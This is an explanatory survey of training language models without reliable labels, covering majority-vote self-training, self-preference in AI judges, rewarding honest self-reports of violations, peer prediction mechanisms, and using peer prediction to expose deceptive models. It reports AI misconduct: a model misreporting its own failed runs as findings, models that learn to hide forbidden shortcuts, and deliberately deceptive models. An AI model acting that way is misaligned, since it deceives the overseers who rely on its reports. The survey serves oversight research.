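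Wilson and colleagues explain this by noting that each update to the model's parameters is the sum of contributions from every question in a batch. A question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it, so the other questions can outweigh a wrong label. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made a right answer more likely on 82% of them.

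Training a model on its own judgement works when the errors push the update in unrelated directions. In a large batch, doubling the number of questions roughly doubles the part of the update they share, while unrelated errors grow only by a factor of about 1.4. Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, majority labels and correct labels gave expected updates in the same direction, within the margin of error. Flipping each correct reward at random with probability ε shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2ε of its size, so a 30% flip rate leaves an update 40% as large in the same direction.

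Errors that share a direction don't cancel. As the batch grows, the sideways part of the update, measured against the update from correct labels, settles at

ε × (s_e/s_g) × √(ρ_e/ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of questions with wrong labels, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and the correct pushes, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how well each kind aligns across questions. If 30% of labels are wrong and the errors are as large and as well aligned as the correct pushes, the sideways part is 0.3, regardless of batch size. It is zero if the errors are unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards using a shared rule based on response length, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

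So the number of wrong labels matters less than whether they have something in common. A widespread misconception would be one such shared error, and a drift towards answering 0 to everything looks like an extreme case. The finding also applies to one update at a time, and small differences can build up over many updates. Training on correct answers still led to a more accurate majority vote.

A pipeline can't tell from the votes which situation it is in. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide errors in majority-vote labels into those caused by sampling too few responses and those that would remain with unlimited responses. More sampling reduces the first kind. The second kind generally can't be identified without outside supervision, so their method addresses only the first. It matched or beat the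 strongest rival method in 24 of 30 tests.

### Delaying the collapse

The simplest safeguard is to test the model on a small set of problems with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and found that accuracy on them peaked at nearly the same time as on the other tests. Stopping training at that peak kept most of the gain. This method checks the model rather than each answer, and it requires far less labelling than the whole training set would.

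They also tried two methods that need no labels. One keeps the original model's majority answers fixed throughout training, which made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. The other trains only on the third of the problems where the original model's votes agree most. This delayed the collapse, and accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data. But votes can agree on a wrong answer, so this method could keep exactly the questions on which the model consistently makes the same mistake.

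Fixed labels helped here, but a frozen scorer ruined the certainty reward, probably because the model can exploit the scorer in ways it can't exploit fixed labels. A fixed label rewards one particular answer to each question, so the model gains nothing by padding its response. A frozen certainty scorer scores any text, so the model can search for text that scores well.

### Do models favour their own work?

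Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested for it with medical questions and found that every model ranked its own answer more favourably than other judges ranked the same answer. Models showed about the same bias towards answers from others in their family, so a model from the same family is not an independent judge. Removing the marking criteria did not weaken the bias, and hiding the models' names would have reduced it very little.

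Some apparent self-preference is poor judging. A weak model may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, and it might choose another model's wrong answer for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by using models of matched ability as a baseline. With that baseline, average self-preference on MATH500 fell by almost 99%, but on a broad multiple-choice exam, 7 of the 11 models still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

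*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference bias and could make it worse. Strong models can also miss flaws in their own work. When the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a task from its staff's work, the model set a limit on response length so low that 22% of its experiment's runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

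The effect of self-preference on training depends on its cause. If a model adds one point to everything it writes, its ranking of its own answers doesn't change, since scores of 3 and 4 become 4 and 5. The extra point does harm when the model compares its answer with a human's 4.5, or decides whether its work is good enough to stop. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may instead favour a style that it also happens to write in. Some of its answers have more of that style than others, so this preference can change their ranking, and training on the model's own grades would reinforce it.

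### Rewarding the report separately from the answer

A pipeline can still use a model's judgement of its own work if it rewards the judgement for being accurate rather than favourable. The proof-writing model of Shao and colleagues earned part of its reward for assessing its proof accurately, even if the proof was worthless. OpenAI's "confessions" method, from December 2025, applies the idea to following instructions. The model reports whether it complied, and training rewards the report separately from the answer.

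Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut and its answer earns the full reward of 1. If admitting the shortcut would forfeit that reward, training will favour hiding it. If the answer and the model's report of whether it took the shortcut are rewarded separately, the answer earns 1 either way, and the report earns 1 if a judge accepts it as accurate. If the judge accepts 95% of true admissions and 70% of false denials, admitting the shortcut earns 0.95 on average and denying it earns 0.70, so training favours admitting it.

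Whether training rewards honesty depends on the judge. If the judge sees no evidence of the shortcut and accepts every denial, a denial earns a reward of 1 and training favours lying. The judge has to accept true admissions more often than false denials. It also has to reject false admissions, or the model may learn to confess to things it didn't do. A judge from the same model family could share the blind spots that led to the violation, and no judge can make a model report a mistake it hasn't noticed.

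The two rewards also have to stay separate. If the pipeline later throws out answers whose reports admit a violation, and the model loses reward as a result, training will again discourage it from admitting violations.

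## Scoring contributors against one another when no outcome can be checked

A pipeline with no answer key or reliable judge can still compare contributors' reports with one another. Peer prediction scores each contributor by how its reports relate statistically to other contributors' reports. This can make honesty an equilibrium, but other equilibria may give contributors equal or higher scores.

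Suppose two raters label chatbot replies as harmful or not harmful. Half the replies are harmful, each rater is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on a reply when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. One rater's label for one reply matches the other's label for a different reply only 50% of the time, by chance.

### Why paying for agreement fails

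The simplest scheme pays two raters 1 each whenever their answers match. Honest raters earn 0.68 on average. If both raters answer yes to everything without looking, each earns 1. This is also an equilibrium, because a rater who starts answering honestly will match less often, but it is uninformative because the reports no longer depend on the items.

Rewarding agreement can fail even when the other rater is honest. Suppose 90% of items are truly yes, and each rater is right 80% of the time on both yes and no items. A rater who sees a no should expect the other rater to answer no only 38% of the time, so answering yes has the higher expected reward. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that an honest rater may expect to be in the minority even when raters' judgements are positively correlated.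 In this example, seeing a no raises the chance that the other rater answers no from 26% to 38%, and better mechanisms reward that increase.

### Scoring with known statistics

The mechanism of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, gave peer prediction its name. It works in three steps:

1. The rater answers yes or no.
2. The pipeline turns the answer into a forecast of what another rater will say. To do this, it must already know how the two raters' answers are related.
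3. A proper scoring rule scores the forecast against the other rater's actual answer.

When 90% of items are yes, an answer of no becomes a forecast that the other rater will say yes with 62% probability, and an answer of yes becomes a forecast of 78%. A rater who saw a no believes the probability is 62%, so falsely answering yes adds about 0.03, the squared difference between the two forecasts, to the expected Brier loss. Honesty is now the better choice even for a rater in the minority, provided that the other rater is honest.

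A pipeline rarely knows these statistics in advance, and uninformative equilibria can still pay more than honest answers. In the balanced example, an answer of yes becomes a forecast of 68%. If the payment is 1 minus the Brier loss, two honest raters average 0.78 each, but two raters who always say yes get 0.90 each. For yes/no questions on which one answer is more common than the other, Kong and colleagues make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other by choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly changing the payments. The pipeline still has to know the statistics to use their method.

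### Asking raters for a forecast as well

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid needing known statistics. A pipeline can ask the raters for the missing information, or it can give them many similar tasks and compare answers across them.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method in which each rater gives an answer and forecasts how many of the others will give each answer. Raters score higher for accurate forecasts and for answers that turn out to be more common than the raters collectively predicted.

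Rewarding answers that are more common than raters predicted removes the advantage of siding with the majority. Suppose many raters judge the same item, and 90% of items are truly "yes". A rater who saw a "no" expects 38% of the others to say "no". But most of the others probably saw a "yes", and they will predict only 22%. The rater therefore expects an average prediction of about 28%, so "no" should turn out to be more common than predicted. That makes "no" the better answer for this rater, even though they expect most others to say "yes".

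Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that the guarantee needs an unlimited number of raters, or at least a very large one, and shows only that honesty earns raters at least as much as other equilibria. Labelling budgets can seldom cover that many raters for every item. Later versions work with small groups, but in one of them, raters who all give the same answer earn the highest possible reward. Forecasts are also awkward to collect, and people are often bad at reasoning about probabilities.

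### Subtracting agreement on unrelated tasks

The second approach uses the fact that raters usually label many items. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a mechanism in which a rater gains 1 point for matching another rater on a shared item and loses 1 point if its answer on a second item matches the other rater's answer on a third. The raters must not know which items they share or which ones the pipeline will use for the deduction.

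Two honest raters match 68% of the time on the shared item and 50% of the time on unrelated ones, so they score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. If both always say yes, they match on every item and score 1 − 1 = 0. Two raters who toss coins average 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working carefully and answering honestly is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives raters a higher reward, even if they differ in accuracy. The mechanism needs only two raters and three items.

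The payment must also cover the rater's effort. Judging an item carefully gains a rater only 0.18 of a point, so if the effort costs the equivalent of 9 cents, a point must be worth more than 50 cents. The gain shrinks when one answer is rare. If only 1% of items are truly yes, two honest raters score about 0.007, and a point would have to be worth more than $12. A pipeline that looks for rare violations would have to pay far more per point or give its raters a more balanced set of items.

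### More than two labels

With more than two labels, subtracting chance agreement does not always give honest raters the highest score. Suppose raters sort photographs into leopards (half of them), monkeys (a quarter) and apes (a quarter). They never confuse leopards with the other animals, but when one rater says monkey, the other says ape 40% of the time. Honest raters match on 80% of shared photos and 37.5% of unrelated ones, so they score 0.425. If they agree to call every ape a monkey, they match on all shared photos and half of unrelated ones, so they score 0.50.

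Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, fix this with a mechanism called correlated agreement. For each pair of labels i and j, it uses the difference

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)

where P(i, j) is the probability that one rater says i and the other says j about the same item. If the difference is positive, the mechanism counts the pair as a match. Monkey and ape then match each other, and honest raters score 0.50 as well.

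Honest raters' score is the sum of the positive differences, and no strategy can score higher. In the two-rater example, the difference is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 for yes/yes and for no/no, and −0.09 for the mixed pairs, so honest raters again score 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. A rater whose answers don't depend on the items always scores 0, because the differences in each row and column add up to zero.

Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. No strategy scores higher than honest reporting, and answering without looking scores strictly lower, but some strategies that lose information can tie with honest reporting. In the photo example, raters who call every ape a monkey score exactly as high as honest ones. Strong truthfulness is a stricter standard, under which raters can tie with honest ones only if they all swap labels in the same way.

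Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 assessments that students on 17 online courses gave one another, covering 104 questions. A scoring rule that counts only identical grades as agreement was strongly truthful for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Adjacent grades were usually correlated, so graders could have raised their scores by reporting them as a single grade. The correlated agreement rule was informed truthful for every question and could come close to the stricter standard of strong truthfulness for about half.

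The pipeline only has to estimate which differences are positive, and it can do this from the reports. It splits the items into two halves and scores each half using statistics from the other, so a rater's answer doesn't affect the rule that scores it. The number of items needed grows with the cube of the number of labels. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) uses correlated agreement to reward federated clients without ground truth.

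### Kong's determinant mechanism

Under the mechanisms described so far, honesty is a best choice only if other raters are honest. Yuqing Kong's determinant mechanism makes honesty a best choice whatever the other rater does, as long as each rater treats all tasks the same way. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) describes this stronger guarantee as dominant truthfulness under consistent strategies.

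In the simplest version, two raters answer the same four yes/no questions, which the pipeline splits into two pairs. If each rater answers yes to one question in a pair and no to the other, the pair scores +1 when their answers match and −1 when they are opposite. Otherwise it scores 0. The payment is the product of the two pair scores.

In the two-rater example, the payment is the product of two pair scores. Each pair scores 0.18 on average when the raters are honest, so honest raters earn 0.18², or about 0.03. Random or careless answers multiply the average pair score by a factor between −1 and 1, which can't raise the payment. Always saying yes makes the factor 0. Swapping yes and no makes it −1, but the sign disappears when the two scores are multiplied, so a rater who swaps the labels earns as much as an honest one, even if the other rater doesn't swap.

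### Estimating reliability instead of asking for it

Peer scores can also replace a self-reported reliability with an estimate. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that a rater's expected score rises with its true accuracy, as long as the other rater does better than guessing. On balanced yes/no tasks, raters with accuracies p and q score on average

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)/2

A rater with 60% accuracy scores 0.06 against a rater with 80% accuracy, and one with 90% accuracy scores 0.24. If a rater claims 90% accuracy but averages 0.06, the pipeline can weight that rater as 60% accurate and ignore the claim.

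With three raters, the pipeline can calculate each one's accuracy from their pairwise scores, even if none is known beforehand. Suppose the scores are 0.24 for A and B, 0.08 for A and C, and 0.06 for B and C. Multiplying the first two scores, dividing by the third and doubling the result gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, where a is A's accuracy. If A is better than chance, it is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 60% for C.

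Estimating a rater's accuracy this way takes a lot of data. Each score is −1, 0 or 1, so the estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points after 100 scored items and still nearly 4 points after 1,000. The calculation also assumes that raters answer honestly and make independent errors. Two accounts that copy each other agree on everything and look perfectly accurate, so a company that enters several models could give all of them a high estimated reliability.

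### Swapped labels

The table gives the average payment for each rater in the balanced two-rater example, with the known-statistics mechanism paying 1 minus the Brier loss.

| What the raters do | Simple agreement | Known statistics | Subtracting unrelated agreement | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Both always say yes | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
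| Both swap yes and no | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| One is honest, one swaps | 0.32 | 0.65 | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| Both follow a free shared cue | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Two raters who both swap yes and no earn exactly as much as two honest raters under every mechanism in the table, because their answers have the same statistics. Kong and Schoenebeck prove more generally that, for any non-trivial mechanism that uses only reports and any way of swapping the labels, there is some setting in which swapping earns at least as much as honest reporting.

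The swap is a limited concern because raters would have to agree on it and would gain nothing by it. Under the mechanism that subtracts unrelated agreement, a rater who swaps alone loses 0.18 per item on average. A few items with known answers would also reveal the swap, since a rater who should get about eight in ten right would get about two. Kong and Schoenebeck also designed a mechanism under which honest reporting ties only with swaps and scores strictly higher than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy.

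### Cheap shared cues

A much more serious problem is that raters can also coordinate on something irrelevant that they both see without effort. Suppose each item has a title, and both raters say yes whenever the title has an even number of letters. If half the titles do, the raters always match on the same item and match half the time on different items. Their score is the difference, 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, which is nearly three times the honest score, and neither has to read an item to get it.

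In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) study mechanisms that pay raters based only on their reports, need no advance knowledge of the reports' statistics, and work for any group of three or more raters. They prove that for every such mechanism, there is a situation in which every rater is better off if they all report a cue that takes little effort to observe than if they all do honest work.

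The proof relies on the fact that the mechanism's payments depend only on the reports, whichever kind of information the raters are reporting. Suppose raters could report either of two things about each item, and one pays at least as well as the other. In some possible situation, that one is a cue that takes no effort, and the other is the careful judgement the designer wants. Even if both pay equally, raters are better off reporting the cue because it saves them effort.

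Honesty is still an equilibrium in the example. A rater who follows the cue while the other is honest scores 0, because the cue is unrelated to the honest answers. But suppose the pipeline pairs many raters at random and a share x of them follow the cue. Those raters then score 0.50x on average, while honest raters score 0.18(1 − x). Raters who follow the cue score higher once x passes about 26%, and the threshold is even lower if we count the effort of rating honestly.

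The determinant mechanism also has this problem, as the last row of the table shows. Its guarantee covers anything a rater might do with its judgement of the item, but not the choice to judge something else instead.

### Removing the cues

The impossibility result shows only that a harmful cue can exist, so a given set of tasks may not have one. Shnayder and colleagues reply that raters have no reason to switch to a cue if honest work scores higher than any cue could.

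In the two-rater example, answering from a perfectly shared cue earns 2v(1 − v), where v is the share of items for which the cue gives a yes. Honest rating earns 0.18 before subtracting effort, so a cue that gives the same answer on more than 90% of items earns less than honesty. A cue that gives a yes on half the items also earns less if the raters agree on it less than 68% of the time. To reduce that agreement, a designer can hide titles and authors' names, standardise the formatting, or show each rater the same material in a different layout.

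Hiring better raters is not enough, because two raters who are each right 95% of the time would score only 0.405, less than if they both reported a balanced cue that both can see. Some cues, such as the length of an essay, are also part of the item. Frongillo and colleagues doubt that a designer can remove every cue, and note that details such as an item's category may influence even well-meaning raters.

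### Random checks with flat pay

Gao and colleagues compare peer prediction with a simpler scheme. With some probability, the pipeline obtains a trusted evaluation of the item and pays the rater for agreeing with it. Otherwise, it pays a flat amount. Other raters' answers never affect the payment, so honesty can be the best choice whatever they do. The audit rate must be high enough that

audit rate × (check payment for honest work − check payment for the best effortless answer) ≥ cost of effort

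Suppose careful work costs 0.03 per item and the trusted evaluator is always right. When the pipeline audits an item, it pays 1 for a match and subtracts 1 for a match on unrelated items, as before. Honest work then earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 per audited item, while relying on the cue earns 0. Auditing 0.03/0.30 = 10% of items is therefore enough to cover the cost of careful work. If the trusted evaluator is right only 80% of the time, honest work earns 0.18 per audited item and the required audit rate rises to about 17%.

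Adding peer prediction on the unaudited items increases the number of audits needed, because the peer payments reward raters for following the cue. With an audit rate of a, honest raters earn 0.30a + 0.18(1 − a) − 0.03 per item, and raters who all follow the cue earn 0.50(1 − a). Honest raters earn as much only when a reaches about 56%. Even then, the guarantee is weaker than with audits alone, because honesty is the best-paid equilibrium but not each rater's best choice whatever the others do.

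The result also holds for any peer prediction mechanism that meets a simple sufficient condition. The condition is that, if effort were no burden and there were no audits, the raters' best strategy that takes no effort would be an equilibrium that pays them all more than honesty. When a mechanism meets this condition, flat pay with audits never needs a higher audit rate than the mechanism with audits, however burdensome the effort is. Gao and colleagues show that the condition holds for all the mechanisms they knew of that need no advance statistics and work with small groups, including those of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues. For mechanisms that also collect forecasts, the proof requires a scoring rule that treats the possible answers symmetrically.

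The comparison assumes that raters share a cue that they can observe without effort, that is equally likely to point to any of the answers, and that is less informative about true quality than careful work. If raters have no such cue, the sufficient condition may fail and peer prediction may reduce the number of audits needed. The result concerns the number of audits, not money, because Gao and colleagues had in mind rewards such as grades and points, which cost the designer nothing.

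Dasgupta and Ghosh object that checking enough items at random to create the right incentives wastes too much effort. Auditing 10% of a million labels, for example, takes 100,000 trusted evaluations. Paying ten times as much on audited items would cut the audit rate to 1% but make pay more variable, while the version with peer prediction would still need a rate of about 11%. Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system with random checks and flat pay worked well in a study covering three years of a large university class.

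A few trusted evaluations can support peer prediction in other ways. In a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues, trusted evaluators check only a top layer of students, and peer prediction gives students in each lower layer an incentive to be honest. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, but students must know which layer they are in. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if each item has any chance of getting a trusted rater who is right more than half the time, honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium, even if the pipeline doesn't know who the trusted raters are.

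That result assumes raters have no other cue to follow. Suppose 1% of raters are trusted. If everyone else always says yes, a rater who starts working honestly gains only 0.01 × 0.18 = 0.0018 points per item, so a point must be worth a great deal to make the effort worthwhile. If everyone else follows a cue instead, the rater would give up about 0.50 points for that tiny gain and has no reason to change.

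### When nobody can check

Audits are no help when no trusted evaluation exists, as with the long-run effects of a policy. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose using a better-informed contributor in place of the truth. Their market works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give a probability of their own.
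2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. If this is 5%, the market collects 20 forecasts on average.
3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Each earlier forecaster is paid for how much closer its forecast came to the final one than the forecast just before it did.

The final forecaster has seen the most information, so the final forecast can stand in for the truth. Forecasters too close to the end receive a flat fee, because the final forecast would not contain enough new information to judge them fairly. If everyone repeats the same number, no one earns a reward for improving on the previous forecast.

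Honest forecasting is an equilibrium in this market, but only under strong assumptions. The forecasters must be risk neutral, reason perfectly about probabilities and start from the same beliefs. Their private information must also be independent once the true answer is fixed. Forecasters who privately rely on the same misleading source violate this independence assumption, so the market does not solve the problem of shared cues.

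### When raters know more than they can report

Most of this theory assumes that a rater's private judgement takes the same form as the report, such as yes or no. In practice, a rater may think an essay is slightly above average but have to report either high or low. Frongillo and colleagues studied what happens when judgements are finer than reports. In their main model, the true quality of items follows a bell curve, and each rater perceives an item's quality with some random error. The designer announces a cutoff above which raters should say high.

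Rewarding simple agreement fails for almost any cutoff between "low" and "high". Suppose average quality is 0, the cutoff is 0.1, and a rater's impression is 0.11. The rater should say "high", but the chance that another rater's impression is above 0.1 is only 48%, so "low" is slightly more likely to match. When borderline raters switch to "low", the effective cutoff rises and the next group has a reason to switch. Over time, everyone ends up saying "low". A cutoff of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but even the smallest error moves raters towards all saying "low" or all saying "high".

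Subtracting chance agreement prevents this collapse, but it moves the cutoff to the middle. Suppose the designer sets a cutoff of 1, so that 76% of answers are low. A rater whose impression is exactly 1 expects another rater to say low about 66% of the time. This is less than the 76% expected by chance, so answering high has a higher expected score than answering low. Borderline raters switch to high, and the cutoff falls until half of all answers are high. A teacher who wanted to reserve high marks for the top quarter of essays would end up giving them to half. The determinant mechanism and a small-group version of Prelec's method lead to the same cutoff.

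The remedy is to ask raters for finer grades and convert them to low or high afterwards. In one version of the model, raters use four grades, and adjacent grades count as matches. They settle on cutoffs of about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The designer can then use any of the three as the line between low and high, which puts about 70%, 50% or 30% of items in the high group, but still can't place the cutoffs freely.

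### Experiments with people

Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. Prelec's method heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying participants by their scores led to more truthful answers. Gao and colleagues cite three other experiments, published between 2011 and 2014, in which people answered truthfully under peer prediction.

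A 2014 experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, found the opposite. One group received peer prediction payments and the other flat pay. According to Kong and colleagues, the flat-pay group reported truthfully more often, while Gao and colleagues describe participants in the study as colluding on uninformative equilibria.

Participants in that experiment only had to report a signal they had already received, so those on flat pay had no effort to avoid. They were also told the payoffs but not that honesty was an equilibrium, which the designer of a real survey would have good reason to explain. Shnayder and colleagues point out that one of the more favourable studies offered many possible answers, which made it harder for people to coordinate on a single one. A designer who wants to use peer prediction should therefore test it on the actual task, with a flat-pay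 group for comparison and some items whose answers are known.

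## Peer prediction applied to language models

Peer prediction for human raters mostly compares short answers such as yes or no. Language models write long answers and rarely use the same words, so counting matches doesn't work. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, instead give an answer a high score if it helps a third model predict what another model wrote. In their tests, the method exposed deceptive answers from models far larger than the one making the predictions. It also failed in several settings, so a designer should test it on questions with known answers before relying on it.

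### How the score works

The models under evaluation are called participants. The method works as follows:

1. Every participant answers the same question.
2. The pipeline picks one participant as the source and another as the target.
3. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's exact answer, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it.
4. The source's score is log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).
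5. The pipeline repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and averages each participant's scores as a source.

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a 25% chance without seeing the source's answer. An honest source that raises this to 60% scores log(0.60/0.25), or 0.88, while a deceptive source that lowers it to 10% scores −0.92. The target earns nothing in that round, but participants don't know which role an answer will play, so they have no reason to write a worse answer for the target role.

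The expert reads three earlier questions with answers from two students, Alice and Bob, then a new question with Alice's answer. The software then calculates, word by word, the probability that the expert gives to Bob's actual answer. Answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included the reasoning.

The pipeline turns the scores into a training reward by pairing the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one. It then trains the model on these pairs, as in self-rewarding training.

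### What the theorems assume and promise

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely every combination of answers is. Everyone answering honestly is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. This is because honest participants' average score equals the mutual information between their answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Altering an answer can lose information about the other participant's answer but can't add any.

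The two raters who are each right 80% of the time on balanced yes/no questions score 0.066 if they report honestly. If both always say yes, the expert can predict the target without help, and the score is 0. If both swap yes and no, and the expert knows it, they score 0.066 again, so honesty is not the only equilibrium. If both follow the same effortless cue, which points to yes half the time, they score 0.69, about ten times the honest score. Neither the theorem nor the determinant mechanism's guarantee rules this out.

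The second theorem lets beliefs differ, provided that participants and experts draw them independently from the same population and the differences are bounded. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium. "Enough" can be a lot. The number required of each is

(16B/ε) × log(B/ε + A/δ)

where B limits how strongly answers are related and how far beliefs differ, ε is the most that a participant could gain by lying, A is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With B = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,024 characters, it requires about 1.6 million. Smaller pools may still work, but the main experiments used a handful of participants and often a single expert, so their results have to stand on their own.

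### Training a deceptive model to be truthful again

Qiu and colleagues first damaged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. These ranked answers came from four copies of the original Llama model, one of which was told to deceive. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters.

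The training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter judge, which was about 50 times the size of the expert. The pipeline used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards.

However, three of the four participants were honest, and the deception was deliberate and constant. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The experiment therefore shows that training with the score can undo a large, artificial loss of honesty, but not that it can make an ordinary model more truthful.

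### Small experts and much larger participants

The evaluation used 37,079 questions in 85 domains, from mathematics to law. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, Llama models with 405 billion parameters tended to score higher than those with 70 billion, which tended to score higher than those with 8 billion.

Qiu and colleagues tested resistance to deception by giving copies of the same model either honest or deceptive instructions and measuring how well the scores distinguished the two groups. A model used as an ordinary judge did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size, and its advantage grew with the size gap, which Qiu and colleagues call inverse scaling.

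They explain it by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer alone, so a witness changes little, but a weak juror has to rely on the witness, so an honest one helps a lot and a dishonest one hurts a lot. For example, an able expert might give the target's answer a 90% chance alone, 92% after an honest source and 85% after a deceptive one. The two sources' scores differ by only 0.08. They differ by 1.79 for the weak expert in the earlier example, who went from 25% alone to 60% after the honest source and 10% after the deceptive one.

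The pattern also held when the deceptive model had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, and when the participants came from three model families, with as many deceptive models as honest ones. So the method doesn't work merely by rewarding similarity to an honest majority.

### Where the same method fails

A score that detects deliberate deception may still be poor at detecting mistakes. Qiu and colleagues also measured the correlation between scores and whether each answer was correct, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

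| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that even good scores correlate only weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome, but this doesn't explain a negative correlation. The juror comparison doesn't explain it either, because it shows only why an able expert's scores would be uninformative. A designer with access to the larger judge would have done better to use it here.

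Results also varied by subject. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A pipeline that ranked models by their peer prediction scores on general knowledge would tend to place less accurate models higher.

Expert size alone doesn't predict success either. In one set of tests, an honest copy of a model outscored its deceptive copy on 80.4% of questions when a 360-million-parameter expert assessed 3-billion-parameter participants. The highest figure, 80.6%, came from a 7-billion-parameter expert assessing 1.5-billion-parameter participants. When a 3-billion-parameter expert assessed 7-billion-parameter participants, the honest copy won only 44.3% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

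The number of deceptive participants also matters. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when one was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The theorems cover a participant that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

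Peer prediction also takes more computation than using a judge. A run over the whole question set, with two 8-billion-parameter participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, took 20 to 80 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI processor). A judge of the expert's size took 10 to 30 GPU hours for an ordinary evaluation of one such participant. The number of source–target pairs per question grows roughly with the square of the number of participants, from 2 pairs with two participants to 90 with ten.

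### Models that make the same mistakes

Peer prediction rewards answers that help predict other participants' answers, so it can reward a shared misconception as well as shared knowledge. Suppose most models have learned a popular myth from the web. A model that repeats the myth helps the expert predict the others' answers, while a model that corrects it may mislead the expert. In theory, a good expert could learn that when one model answers a trick question correctly, others often make a particular mistake, but a very small expert seems unlikely to learn this.

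The theorems still hold in this case, because repeating the myth is honest reporting for a model that believes it. Getting true answers therefore also requires that the models' beliefs be mostly right or that their errors be unrelated.

Language models' errors are strongly correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across different companies and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

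The same problem occurs in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

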